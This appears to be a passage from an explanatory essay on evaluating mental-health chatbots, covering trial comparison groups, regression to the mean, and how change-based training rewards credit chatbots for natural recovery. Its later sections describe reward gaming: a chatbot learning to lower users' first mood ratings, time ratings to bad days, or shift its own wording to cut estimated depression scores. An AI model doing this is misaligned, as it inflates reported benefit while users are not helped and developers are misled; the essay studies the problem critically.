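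Among the 17 rapid improvers, extra use went with clearly larger improvements of about 2.0 points for depression and 2.3 for anxiety. But when the three groups are weighted by size, more use went with slightly worse changes in score on both questionnaires. The researchers also grouped people by how much they improved, so the groups cannot provide independent evidence about who benefits from using Ash. Non-responders who used it heavily may have been the ones having the hardest time.

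The relationship between use and improvement was weaker when people had less freedom to decide how much to use the app. Spring Health paid participants $50 for each week in which they used its chatbot for at least an hour, and 75% reached the recommended total of two hours. The correlations between use and improvement were only 0.08 to 0.13 and were not statistically significant. Graupensperger attributes this to the small variation in use, which makes a real effect hard to detect. Payment also makes use depend less on how people feel, which removes some of the false association between use and improvement.

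In the Alongside study, models covering all users showed no relationship between use and later distress. Users who had improved a lot at one month had opened the app more often, but there were only six of them. In the Youper study, people who had more success regulating their emotions with the app improved more, but someone who is already recovering may be more likely to find that an exercise works.

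Van Swearingen and colleagues suggest that encouraging users to return regularly may help them more than encouraging longer conversations. That advice would be sound if regular use caused the improvement, but if people return regularly because they are doing better, a developer could increase active days without improving anyone's life satisfaction.

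## What remains when a comparison group is subtracted

In a randomised trial, dividing the comparison group's improvement by the chatbot group's gives the share of the chatbot group's improvement that would have happened anyway. If the chatbot group improves by 10 points and the comparison group by 6, that share is 60%, and the other 4 points are the estimated effect of offering people the chatbot.

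### A single conversation after a breakup

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) reports a trial of overit, a chatbot designed for one conversation of about 20 minutes. It asks what happened, identifies a painful belief such as "I'll never find love again", and helps the user weigh the evidence and consider other interpretations. The researchers randomly assigned 254 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom to either this conversation or questionnaires alone.

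After a week, distress scores on a 16-question scale had fallen by 9.23 points with the chatbot and 3.68 without it, so 40% of the change occurred anyway. After about a month, the falls were 9.84 and 7.26 points, and the share was 74%.

A company that followed only the chatbot users for a month would have reported an improvement of almost 10 points. The estimated benefit over the comparison group at one month was 2.9 points (confidence interval 0.5 to 5.3). Given that interval, anywhere from about 46% to 95% of the 9.84-point fall may have had causes other than the chatbot. The evidence for a benefit was stronger after one week, when the estimate was 5.4 points (3.0 to 7.7).

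The benefit shrank because the control group improved, not because the chatbot users relapsed. Menzel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have sped up recovery without changing people's eventual level of distress. After 36 days, the control group's average distress was still 2.4 points above the level chatbot users had reached after seven. At its recent rate of improvement, the control group would need almost another month to reach that level. Feeling better several weeks sooner is a real benefit, but if the effect is measured only by a before-and-after score at one month, the whole recovery is attributed to the chatbot.

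The control group's improvement is surprising, because participants' breakups had happened 18 months earlier on average and almost a third were in a new relationship. Distress that fell by 7 points every month would have disappeared long before the trial began. Some breakups were probably much more recent than the average. The trial set no minimum level of distress, but people may have been more likely to join a study about breakups when theirs was troubling them again. Answering questions about the breakup may also have helped, or people may have rated their distress higher the first time they were asked.

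Other features of the trial could have inflated the chatbot's benefit. Only chatbot users saw their distress converted into a "breakup recovery score", which may have influenced later answers. About a third of participants did not answer the one-week survey. The researchers had not originally planned the one-month survey, and they invited only people who had completed the first-day survey.

### Therabot and Mindsurf

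Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a generative chatbot that draws on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. They recruited 210 people who had clinically significant depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them the chatbot, with daily prompts to use it for four weeks, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

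The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that PHQ-9 scores fell by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 on the waiting list after four weeks, and by 7.93 and 4.22 after eight. The share of the Therabot group's improvement that also occurred on the waiting list therefore rose from 43% to 53%.

Unlike in the breakup trial, the benefit held steady, at 3.5 points after four weeks and 3.7 after eight. Both groups kept improving by similar amounts, so the same benefit became a smaller part of a larger total. The comparison group's share of the improvement can therefore rise because the effect is fading or because both groups are still recovering, and readers need the difference in points to tell which.

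Staff also reviewed Therabot's replies after it sent them, and intervened 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The results therefore apply to a chatbot with human supervision, and an unsupervised one might do less well.

*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a much larger six-month trial of 1,964 women in Mexico, recruited through Facebook and Instagram adverts about emotional wellbeing. To join, women had to score at least 3 out of 12 on a short screening questionnaire for depression and anxiety. Half received free access to Mindsurf, an app that combines a CBT-based chatbot with a mood diary and guided exercises. The other half waited six months for it.

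The women began with an average score of about 31 on the WHO-5, a wellbeing scale from 0 to 100 on which higher scores are better. The control group's average rose by 2.7 points after one month and 7.0 after six. Access to the app added an estimated 5.5 points after one month and 4.6 after six. Adding these gives total improvements of about 8.2 and 11.6 points for women with the app, so the share that would have occurred without it grew from 33% to 60%. For perceived stress, that share grew from 61% to 76%.

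The same share cannot be calculated for depression, because the women did not complete the full depression questionnaire at the start. At each follow-up, however, women with access scored 1.5 to 1.7 points lower on the PHQ-8 than the control group. The benefit averaged 0.29 standard deviations across all the mental-health measures and follow-ups. Economists and mental-health experts surveyed by Angelucci and colleagues had forecast only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations for the first two months.

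Several results suggest that this benefit was not due only to participants wanting to please the researchers. Women with access reported missing 0.08 fewer days of work a week, compared with a control average of 0.49, and sleeping about 10 minutes longer a night. Telling a random subset of participants what the study was testing did not make the effects larger. But the control group knew it had no app yet, so the benefit may still include some effect of expecting to feel better.

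### When the comparison group does not improve

Comparison groups sometimes barely improve. In the Mika trial, which tested an app for cancer patients, distress fell by 0.8 points with the app and by 0.1 in the control group, so about an eighth of the change occurred without the app. Patients with a continuing illness may be less likely to recover within a few weeks than people in a temporary bad spell.

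*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) reports an even clearer exception. This pilot trial randomly assigned 147 adults to ChatMind, a chatbot that helps people find small steps towards solving a problem, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to no intervention. Both chatbot groups were told to hold nine conversations over three weeks. PHQ-9 scores fell by about 2.0 points with ChatMind and 1.8 with ChatGPT, but rose by 0.6 in the control group.

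A before-and-after comparison would have understated the benefit here. ChatMind users improved by 2.0 points, which was 2.7 points better than the control group's change. The control group's small rise could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.6 to a rise of 1.9.

Participants did not need to have symptoms to join, and people in psychiatric treatment could not take part, so the sample was less subject to regression to the mean than one chosen for high scores. Disappointment could also have limited the control group's improvement, because access to ChatMind was the only reward for taking part and they had to wait three weeks for it while avoiding other chatbots for psychological support. The estimates are uncertain anyway, because fewer than two-thirds of participants completed the final survey.

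Even within one trial, the control group can improve on some measures and decline on others. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 US undergraduates to either Flourish, a wellbeing app with a chatbot, or a waiting list. Three of the researchers have ties to the company behind the app. The study ran for six weeks of the autumn term and had no symptom cutoff.

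Loneliness, on a scale from 3 to 9, fell by 0.48 points with the app and 0.20 without it. The control group may have improved because many students make friends at that time of year. Negative emotions, on a 36-point scale, fell by 0.55 points with the app and 0.50 without it, so about 90% of the app group's improvement on that measure also occurred in the control group.

Positive emotions rose by 0.45 points among students with the app and fell by 1.27 points in the control group. Mindfulness, which the researchers scored from 0 to 30, fell by 1.74 points in the control group but by only 0.24 points among students with the app. The app seems to have prevented most of a decline that came as the term went on. A study of app users alone would have made this benefit look like a failure and overstated the effect on negative emotions.

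Flourish did not significantly improve depression, anxiety or stress. Its statistically significant benefits were small, and about a quarter of the students did not answer the final survey.

### An app compared with its own mood tracker

Apart from the ChatGPT group in Kuta's trial, all the trials so far compared a product with little or no alternative. Deady, Gregory and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Efficacy of a smartphone app to improve mental health*. They recruited 880 Australian emergency workers with at least moderate distress, including police, paramedics and firefighters. Half received Build Back Better, an app without a chatbot that teaches mindfulness, healthy coping and ways to manage distressing thoughts. The others received a lookalike version with only mood and activity tracking and a page of support-service contacts.

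Distress scores on the K10 questionnaire, which range from 10 to 50, fell by 2.60 points with the full app and 2.67 with the tracker after one month. After three months, the falls were 2.89 and 2.00 points. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. Wellbeing at three months was better in the tracker group, but this was one of many secondary outcomes and could be due to chance.

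The exercises added no clear benefit to whatever mood tracking, expectation and time had already provided. The full app may still be better than no app, because tracking one's mood may itself help. Only 34% of participants completed all the questionnaires at one month and 19% at three months, and dropout was higher with the full app, so a small benefit or a small harm remains possible.

### The shares side by side

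Negative changes are improvements on the distress, depression, stress and loneliness scales, while positive changes are improvements on the wellbeing and positive-emotion scales. The Mindsurf and ChatMind trial figures combine the control group's change with the estimated effect.

| Product | Comparison group | Measure | Time | Change with product | Change in comparison group | Share that occurred anyway |
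|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overit | Questionnaires only | Breakup distress | 7 days | −9.23 | −3.68 | 40% |
| Overit | Questionnaires only | Breakup distress | 1 month | −9.84 | −7.26 | 74% |
| Therabot | Waiting list | PHQ-9 | 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | 43% |
| Therabot | Waiting list | PHQ-9 | 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | 53% |
| Mindsurf | Access after 6 months | WHO-5 wellbeing | 1 month | +8.2 | +2.7 | 33% |
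| Mindsurf | Access after 6 months | WHO-5 wellbeing | 6 months | +11.6 | +7.0 | 60% |
| Mindsurf | Access after 6 months | Perceived stress | 6 months | −1.9 | −1.4 | 76% |
| ChatMind | No intervention | PHQ-9 | 3 weeks | −2.0 | +0.6 | None |
| ChatGPT | No intervention | PHQ-9 | 3 weeks | −1.8 | +0.6 | None |
| Flourish | Waiting list | Loneliness | 6 weeks | −0.48 | −0.20 | 42% |
| Flourish | Waiting list | Positive emotions | 6 weeks | +0.45 | −1.27 | None |
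| Build Back Better | Mood tracking | K10 distress | 1 month | −2.60 | −2.67 | 103% |
| Build Back Better | Mood tracking | K10 distress | 3 months | −2.89 | −2.00 | 69% |

The comparison groups improved in all the trials that required symptoms or distress at entry (Therabot, Mindsurf and Build Back Better). ChatMind and Flourish, which had no cutoff and recruited general users or students, had flat or mixed results in their control groups. Regression to the mean predicts this pattern. The breakup trial doesn't fit it neatly, because its control group improved a great deal without a cutoff, although everyone in it had joined because of a specific painful event.

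When the control group receives nothing, its improvement tends to grow over time as a share of the improvement among product users, because natural recovery continues after the product has had most of its effect. A developer who waits longer before taking the "after" score may therefore record a larger improvement, with a smaller share of it caused by the product.

No standard discount can turn a before-and-after change into an effect, because the share of improvement left after subtracting a comparison group's change differs between trials. Users in the Ash pilot improved by 5.2 PHQ-9 points over ten weeks. That improvement would shrink to 2.4 points if the share left were the same as Therabot's at eight weeks, and to 1.4 points if it were the same as overit's at one month. If the pilot followed the pattern in Kuta's trial, the improvement would not shrink at all. A developer can learn which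 of these is closest only by measuring a comparison group of the same kind of users at the same time.

### Does more use bring more benefit?

Even in a randomised trial, people choose how much to use the app, so comparing heavy and light users has the same weakness as it does in single-group studies. Deady and colleagues, for example, divided the 440 people in the full-app group into 229 who completed none of the app's activities, 151 who completed 1 to 10, and 60 who completed more than 10.

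After one month, distress had fallen by 3.0 points among people who completed no activities, 1.9 among those who completed a few and 2.8 among those who completed more than 10. After three months, it had fallen by 4.7, 1.8 and 2.6 points respectively. People who completed no activities improved at least as much as everyone else, and by three months they had improved significantly more than those who completed a few.

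Deady and colleagues found that distress fell by 2.8 points in a month among the most active users and by a similar amount among people who did no exercises. The exercises cannot explain the fall in the second group, but the researchers might have credited them if they had looked only at the most active users. All three groups started with nearly the same average distress, so a difference in starting scores doesn't explain the result either.

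This does not prove that the exercises were useless or harmful. Some people may have stopped using the app because they felt better, while those who still felt bad kept trying it. Only 72 people in the full-app group answered at three months, and people who ignore an app but still answer its survey may be unusual. Those who completed no activities could still have used the mood tracker. Selection can therefore make heavy use look either less or more helpful than it is.

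Random assignment avoids this problem, and Angelucci and colleagues used it to vary the length of access. After three months, they randomly chose half of the women with Mindsurf to keep full access for another three. By six months, these women had used the app for an average of 242 minutes, 39% more than the 174 minutes for those whose access had ended.

The extra use brought no detectable benefit. Compared with the control group, wellbeing was 3.8 points higher among women with extended access and 5.5 points higher among the others, and the difference between these two groups could easily be due to chance. On the combined mental-health index, the estimated effect of longer access was −0.03 standard deviations. The confidence interval, from about −0.16 to 0.10, rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

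The experiment tested later use, so the first weeks may still have mattered. Use among women assigned to the app fell from 82% in the first week to 10% in the last, yet most of the benefit remained. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that women learned useful habits early and no longer needed the app. Women with access did report more breathing exercises, journaling and regular sleep routines. The researchers calculate that better sleep and healthier behaviour could account for 34% to 48% of the benefit. But they did not randomly assign anyone to sleep better, and better mood can also improve sleep.

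Other trials also provide little evidence that a product must keep people talking to help them. Overit's benefit followed a single conversation. In Kuta's trial, 62% of the ChatGPT group and 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine conversations, but the two groups' depression scores improved almost equally. The products differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of use.

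These results weaken the case that Van Swearingen and colleagues made for encouraging Ash users to return regularly. Regular use could still help. To find out, a developer would need to vary it at random, for example by sending some users more reminders, and then measure everyone's wellbeing, whether or not they kept using the app.

### Pooled effects and stronger comparisons

A real effect often remains after the comparison group's improvement is subtracted. The Therabot, Mindsurf and breakup trials assigned participants at random, so regression to the mean and natural recovery are unlikely to explain the whole difference between groups.

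Across many trials, the remaining benefit is often between a quarter and half of a standard deviation. The 2026 meta-analysis of CBT-oriented chatbots mentioned earlier found an advantage of about 0.5 for depression. Menzel and colleagues cite two lower figures for related programs: an average effect of 0.25 in a review covering 415 trials of single-session interventions (Schleider and colleagues, 2025), and 0.34 across 30 trials of mobile health programs that included reappraisal (Morello and colleagues, 2023). Reappraisal, which overit also uses, means reinterpreting a distressing event. If the standard deviation on the PHQ-9 is 5 points, these effects would equal about 1.3 to 2.5 points.

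*Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a 2025 review of 14 studies, reports consistent short-term reductions in depression but mixed findings for anxiety. In the first randomised trial of a mental-health chatbot, students who used Woebot for two weeks improved about 0.44 standard deviations more on depression than students who received only information. The two groups did not differ significantly on anxiety.

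The benefit usually looks smaller when the comparison group also has something to use. In Kuta's trial, ChatMind's advantage for depression was 0.47 standard deviations over no intervention but 0.03 over ChatGPT. The confidence interval for the comparison with ChatGPT runs from 0.46 in ChatMind's favour to 0.39 in ChatGPT's, so a moderate difference in either direction remains possible. In the emergency-workers trial, mood tracking was ahead of the full app by 0.06 after one month, and the app was ahead by 0.08 after three months.

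Both ChatMind and ChatGPT did better than no intervention by almost half a standard deviation, so the small difference between them does not mean that neither works. They may have helped through something they share, such as the chance to put a problem into words, or through the expectation of help. ChatMind's specially designed sessions had no clear advantage, but ChatGPT may have offered similar advice without being designed to, which makes it a poor substitute for a digital placebo.

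The earlier comparison of sham programs with waiting lists gives a very rough estimate of 0.23 standard deviations for the effect of attention and expectation. A chatbot with an advantage of 0.5 standard deviations over a waiting list might then have an advantage of about 0.27 over a digital placebo, or 1.4 points on the PHQ-9 instead of 2.5.

The time of measurement can matter as much as the comparison group. Overit's advantage fell from 0.70 standard deviations after a week to 0.26 after a month. Menzel and colleagues also cite Kaveladze and colleagues (2026), who studied 12 digital single-session programs for depression. Nearly all produced an immediate improvement, but only two still had an effect after four weeks.

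## How a reward credits the chatbot for recovery it did not cause

A developer who trains a chatbot on before-and-after change rewards it for each user's whole improvement, without subtracting the improvement in a comparison group. The reward therefore includes natural recovery and regression to the mean as well as any effect of the chatbot. This extra improvement distorts training when the chatbot gives some replies more often than others to people who are about to recover and the learning program does not adjust for this.

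### Two parts of the change reward

Let s be the user's state at the start and a the chatbot's reply. The state covers everything that affects how the user's wellbeing is likely to change, such as their present mood, their usual mood and what is happening in their life. The change reward is then

reward = τ(s, a) + g(s) + chance.

The effect of the reply, τ(s, a), is the difference that reply a makes to a user in state s, compared with a standard reply. The recovery term, g(s), is the expected change in that user after the standard reply. The chance term covers the effects of unpredictable events before the follow-up and averages zero.

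In the mood model used earlier, g(s) = c(m − x), where m is the user's usual mood, x is their mood at the start and c is the share of the gap between the two that closes by the follow-up. If half the gap closes, a user whose usual mood is 6 gains 1.5 points from recovery when they start at 3 and nothing when they start at 6. If they start at 8, on an unusually good day, they can expect to lose 1 point.

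The developer records only the total, so a reward of 2 from the first user could mean that the reply added 0.5 points to the recovery, or that the reply subtracted 0.5 points and good news added 1.

### Random replies

Suppose the developer tosses a coin to choose between replies A and B for users in the same state. Apart from chance, the difference between the two average rewards is

[τ(s, A) + g(s)] − [τ(s, B) + g(s)] = τ(s, A) − τ(s, B).

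The recovery term is the same for both replies, so it cancels when they are compared. Assigning replies by coin toss also works when users are in different states, provided the odds are the same for everyone, because both replies then reach the same mix of people.

Recovery still adds noise. If half the users start at 3 and half at 6, one reply will by chance go to slightly more of the users who start at 3. With 500 conversations for each reply, this would typically shift the difference in average reward by about 0.05 points, and with 50,000, by about 0.005. The two replies are equally likely to benefit.

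Reinforcement learning can work properly even if the policy chooses different replies for different states. Many algorithms raise the probability of each reply in proportion to its reward, and take a larger step for replies that the policy seldom chooses. If π(a|s) is the probability of reply a for a user in state s, the recovery term contributes on average

g(s) × Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = g(s) × ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = 0

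to the update. Here ∇ stands for the effect of a small adjustment to the policy. The probabilities of all the possible replies always add up to 1, so no adjustment can change their sum. A recovery of 1.5 points pushes a common reply up often but slightly, and a rare reply up seldom but strongly, and these pushes cancel out.

This works only if the program compares replies given to the same kind of user, and some programs do not. A developer might average the reward for each technique over all conversations, or train a model to score each reply without the messages before it. Old records cause a similar problem if whoever chose the replies had information that the program lacks. For example, a clinician may have read the user's history, or the user may have picked an exercise from a menu because of how they felt.

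### Calming and planning

A hypothetical support chatbot has two styles. The calming style acknowledges the user's feelings and leads a breathing exercise, and the planning style helps them decide what to do next. Every user's usual mood is 6, and half of any gap between their starting mood and 6 closes by the follow-up. Half of the conversations start at 3 and half at 6. The chatbot uses the calming style in 80% of the conversations that start at 3 and 20% of those that start at 6, and the planning style in the rest.

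The table shows the average change in mood over 1,000 conversations.

| Mood at start | Style | Conversations | Change if neither style has an effect | Change if planning adds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Calming | 400 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| 3 | Planning | 100 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| 6 | Calming | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Planning | 400 | 0 | +0.5 |
| All | Calming | 500 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| All | Planning | 500 | +0.3 | +0.8 |

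When neither style has any effect, calming earns an average reward of 1.2 and planning earns 0.3. Unlike noise, this gap of 0.9 does not shrink with more data. If planning adds half a point for everyone, it earns more than calming at each starting mood, but its overall average is still lower, at 0.8 compared with 1.2. Planning would have to add more than 0.9 points to have the higher overall average.

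A program that acted on these averages would replace planning with calming, and users would lose a real benefit. The average change over all conversations would fall from 1.0 to 0.75, whereas using only planning would raise it to 1.25. Comparing overall averages therefore ranks whole policies correctly, as long as the same mix of users keeps arriving, but comparing the averages for each style does not.

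Further training may not correct the mistake. Suppose each round multiplies the odds of calming by the same factor at both starting moods. Eventually nearly all replies are calming, but the few remaining planning replies still go mostly to people who start at 6. Calming's average approaches 0.75 and planning's approaches 0.59, so training continues to increase the odds of calming.

Rewarding the later mood instead of the change would reverse the bias. If neither style has any effect, users who start low end at 4.5 and the others at 6, so calming would earn an average reward of 4.8 and planning 5.7.

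The credit a reply receives depends on more than the user's starting score. Suppose every user starts at 3, but half are in a dip from 6 and the other half always feel this low. If the chatbot reassures 80% of the first group and suggests that the other 20% see a doctor, and does the reverse for the second group, reassurance earns an average reward of 1.2 and the suggestion earns 0.3. The suggestion looks worse because it goes mostly to people with lasting problems. Congratulations can look worse still, because a chatbot that congratulates users on unusually good days will often record a fall in mood afterwards.

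### Ash's techniques and depression severity

The chatbot in this example adapts to the user's mood, as a good human supporter would. In the Ash pilot, Hull and colleagues found a similar pattern in real conversations. They divided the transcripts of 286 participants into segments of at least six turns and used automatic classifiers to look for ten families of therapeutic technique. Three clinical psychologists checked 55 excerpts. At least two of them agreed with the classifiers on 41 of the 44 excerpts where a technique had been found, and on all 11 where none had.

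Ash used several techniques more often with people who started with more severe depression. For each standard deviation of extra depression (about 5 points on the PHQ-9), the odds that a segment encouraged someone to turn to the people around them (support mobilisation) were 1.29 times as high. The odds ratio was 1.22 for experiential exercises and metaphors, and 1.18 for involving users in decisions about the work. Grounding exercises were more common with higher anxiety (odds ratio 1.25). Ash had no access to the questionnaire scores, so these differences must have come from the conversations themselves.

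Higher PHQ-9 scores also went with a larger share of clinical techniques and a smaller share of non-clinical conversation over the next two weeks. If a developer rewarded Ash for improvement and averaged the rewards by type of content, clinical techniques would probably get too much credit and non-clinical conversation too little.

The dependence was much weaker than in the calming and planning example. Support mobilisation appeared in 7.8% of segments, and an odds ratio of 1.29 would raise that to about 9.8% for someone one standard deviation more depressed than average. In the example, a comparable dependence would mean that the chatbot used calming in 56% of low starts and 44% of the others. Even if neither response had any effect, calming would then score 0.84 and planning 0.66, so planning would have to actually be more than 0.18 points better to score higher.

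Even a small bias could change the ranking of techniques. Segments with support mobilisation would come from people who started roughly 1.2 PHQ-9 points higher than those without it. With correlations of 0.8 to 0.6 between starting and later scores, regression to the mean adds 0.2 to 0.4 points of improvement for each extra point at the start. The technique would therefore be credited with about 0.25 to 0.5 points of improvement it did not cause. The earlier rough estimate of a whole chatbot's advantage over a digital placebo was 1.4 points, and the true difference between two techniques is probably much smaller.

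The bias may have been smaller in this sample because people who improved and people who did not had similar starting scores. Hull and colleagues do not settle whether matching techniques to severity affects outcomes.

### Flight instructors and other teachers

People can make the same mistake when they learn from experience. In the 1970s, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky described it among experienced flight instructors, who had noticed that cadets usually did worse after praise for an exceptionally good landing and better after harsh criticism for a bad one. The instructors concluded that criticism works and praise does harm. Duke University's teaching page *The Regression Effect* explains that the landing after a very bad one should be closer to average whether or not anyone reprimands the student.

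Suppose landings average 6 out of 10, and the scores of consecutive landings correlate at 0.3. After a landing scored 3, the next one averages 5.1, and after a 9 it averages 6.9. Criticism after the 3 therefore appears to add 2.1 points, and praise after the 9 appears to subtract 2.1. If praise actually raised the next score by half a point and criticism lowered it by half a point, criticism would still appear to add 1.6 points and praise to subtract 1.6.

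Punishment can seem to work better than praise even when neither has any effect. Suppose a pupil's arrival times vary at random, and a teacher reprimands the pupil after unusually late arrivals and praises them after unusually early ones. The pupil's next arrival will usually be earlier after a reprimand and later after praise, so the teacher may conclude that reprimands work better. In *Punishment Without Cause*, Notz, Boschman and Bruning (2001) ran a field experiment in which subordinates' performance was entirely random. The results partially supported the prediction that leaders would wrongly learn to prefer punishment.

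A comparison with untreated cases can prevent some errors of this kind. *Causal illusions in the classroom*, an article about teachers' false beliefs, describes a standard measure of the evidence that a cause has an effect:

Δp = p(outcome | cause) − p(outcome | no cause).

A positive Δp means the outcome is more likely when the cause is present. But this comparison misleads if the cases with and without the cause differ in other ways. In the calming and planning example, ignoring chance, 80% of users improve after a calming conversation and 20% after a planning one. Δp for calming is therefore 0.6, but it is zero among users with the same starting mood.

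The flight instructors saw every landing before they commented on it, so they had the information they needed to avoid the mistake. A language model likewise has the user's distressed messages in its input, but these help only if the training method compares the reward with what usually follows such messages.

### What Ash's developers reward

The public accounts of Ash's training do not describe a before-and-after reward. Van Swearingen and colleagues expect purpose-built tools to use rewards "focused on health improvement" and cite the Ash pilot as an example, but they do not say how developers calculate those rewards. In the pilot paper, Hull and colleagues say that clinicians' annotations and human feedback on replies shaped the model's behaviour, with 15,500 annotations collected by September 2026. They use the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 to evaluate Ash and do not mention using them as rewards.

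The most detailed account is *Training Ash, Slingshot AI's foundation LLM for psychology*, from Nebius, which supplied computing power for the training. It describes a reward that combines three sources. A model trained on thousands of comparisons by clinical experts carries the most weight. The second source draws on real sessions, using ratings, signs such as returning to the app, and cues in users' language. The third is a general-purpose language model that acts as a judge. Radical Ventures, an investor in Slingshot, says the training encourages long-term behavioural change but does not explain how Slingshot measures it.

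When clinicians or a language model compare two replies to the same message, natural recovery favours neither, because both replies are for the same user at the same moment. Signals from real sessions are more likely to reflect changes the chatbot did not cause. People may return to the app because they are having another bad week, and their messages may sound calmer the next day because they have slept. A reply often given to people in a crisis could therefore be credited with their later visits or calmer language. Whether this happens in Ash depends on how the developer adjusts for the user's state, which Nebius does not describe.

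Radical Ventures also says that Slingshot uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This algorithm generates several responses to the same starting point and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Subtracting the average removes the recovery term. This is easy when a model scores the responses immediately, but impossible when the reward is a real user's wellbeing a week later, because that user can receive only one of the responses.

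### Training on simulated emotions

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Tencent trained a chatbot using the emotions of simulated users as the reward. A language model played people seeking support in 500 scenarios and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply. The chatbot's reward was the final score divided by 100. The best version of this training raised a small open model's average score on separate test scenarios from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the best commercial model tested (82.4).

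The reward is the final score, not the change from the starting score. When several conversations start from the same simulated user, subtracting the starting score from each would not change their ranking. Wang and colleagues ran four conversations from each starting point when they trained with GRPO.

The simulator comes from *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Each simulated user has a personality, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting advice or sincere praise. The new emotion score depends only on this description, the conversation so far and the previous score. Nothing happens to the user outside the chat. The simulated user does not sleep, hear from a friend or gradually get over an argument, so the usual causes of natural recovery are missing.

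The model playing the user could still simulate a person who calms down during a conversation whatever the chatbot writes. The RLVER results suggest that this was uncommon, because 76% of the test conversations with the untrained chatbot ended with an emotion score below 10. If the simulated users had tended to recover on their own, fewer of them should have ended at the bottom of the scale, even after poor replies.

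The simulated users do not recover on their own, so a change in their scores mostly reflects the chatbot's replies. But the simulation also cannot show how users would have felt a week later, or which of them would have recovered without help. If a developer later trains the same chatbot on real users' scores, the reward will include natural recovery for the first time.

Wang and colleagues also calculated each type of reply's contribution by averaging the change in emotion over every use of it. They used this figure to interpret the training, not as the reward. During training, praise and deep empathy became more frequent, while advice remained rare. The average contributions of praise and deep empathy rose from negative to strongly positive. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reward steered the chatbot from shallow solutions to genuine empathy.

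These averages are weaker evidence than the overall scores. A single reply can contain both praise and advice, and each is then credited with the whole change. The calculation also ignores the emotion score before the reply. A simulated user at 95 can gain at most 5 points, so a technique the chatbot uses late in successful conversations may look less effective than one it uses early. The result for praise also may not carry over to real users. A user praised on an unusually good day could score high at the end of the chat and lower on the next questionnaire.

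The choice of simulator affects the reward too. Zhang and colleagues had different language models play the user and found that the same chatbots scored an average of 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3 and 64.8 with GPT-4o, though their ranking hardly changed. GPT-4o gave higher scores to superficial reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!", so training chatbots with it as the simulated user might encourage more such replies.

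To support the emotion score, Zhang and colleagues report that it correlates at 0.82 with ratings on an established measure of helping relationships, but a language model made those ratings by reading the simulated users' inner thoughts. The correlation shows that the simulation is internally consistent, but it doesn't show whether real people would feel the same way.

### Depression scores estimated from conversations

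A developer could also estimate users' symptoms from what they write. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues at Slingshot AI trained a language model to estimate PHQ-9 scores from users' first week of conversation with Ash (*Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, 2026). In a test on 422 other users, estimated and actual scores correlated at 0.67 and differed by an average of 3.98 points. The paper proposes using the estimates to monitor symptoms, detect deterioration and adapt support, but not as a reward.

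Tieleman and colleagues note that people whose depression does not improve tend to stop completing the PHQ-9 sooner, which makes average improvement look too large. A reward based on depression severity estimated from conversations could still include these people if they kept talking to the chatbot. But it would also credit the chatbot for natural recovery, because even a perfectly accurate estimate would fall as the user recovered, whatever the cause.

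The estimates also measure change imprecisely. Based on the published correlation and the spread of PHQ-9 scores, a single estimate has a typical error of about 4.7 points. If the errors at the start and end were independent, the error in the difference would be about 6.7 points, more than the six-point improvement in the first example. That error would be smaller if the model made similar errors for the same person both times. Tieleman and colleagues have not yet validated the estimates against changes within users.

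The model tends to overestimate low scores and underestimate high ones. If the same compression applied to changes within a person, a true fall from 20 to 10 would appear as a fall of about 4.5 points. The training data also paired conversations from the first week with PHQ-9 scores from before the first conversation. If users had begun to recover by the time of these conversations, the model may have learned to associate their calmer language with their earlier, higher scores.

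The model estimates depression from Ash's messages as well as the user's. Ash uses some techniques more with severely depressed people, so its replies may contain clues to severity. Tieleman and colleagues cite an earlier finding that many models trained on a set of clinical interviews gained accuracy from the interviewer's scripted questions instead of the participants' answers. If the Ash estimates similarly depend in part on Ash's replies, a chatbot could lower a user's estimated depression by changing its own wording, even if the user felt no better.

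## How the score can rise without anyone being helped

A reward based on the change in a user's rating can give a chatbot credit for natural recovery, even if the chatbot has no influence over the first rating. If it does have some influence, training may also favour replies that make the first rating worse, because lowering that rating by one point increases the reward as much as raising the later one by a point.

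If some ways of opening a conversation lead users to give lower first ratings, those openings will tend to receive higher improvement scores and become more common, even if the chatbot has no plan to lower the ratings.

### Four ways to earn a larger change

Suppose a user's mood averages 6 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and varies independently from day to day. If the app asks for both ratings on ordinary days, the expected change is zero. If the first rating always came from the worst of seven days, it would average about 4, and the expected improvement would be about 2 points. Taking the second rating on the best of seven days would raise the expected improvement to about 4 points. Real moods carry over from one day to the next, which makes these gains smaller, and a chatbot can't predict which day will be worst. But asking for the first rating when a user sounds upset could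 still produce part of the gain, and it also looks like good care.

The chatbot's questions before the first rating can also lower that rating. A user who has spent ten minutes listing everything that went wrong this month may give a 4 instead of a 5. If the conversation changed only how they used the scale, the chatbot's score rises by one point and the user is no worse off. If it really lowered their mood, most of the drop would fade by itself. In the mood model used earlier, where 60% of any gap remains after each week, only 0.13 of the lost point would remain after four weeks, so the score would rise by 0.87 points even though the chatbot had made the user feel worse. Clinicians have good reasons to ask about problems early on, so such questions alone are not evidence of manipulation.

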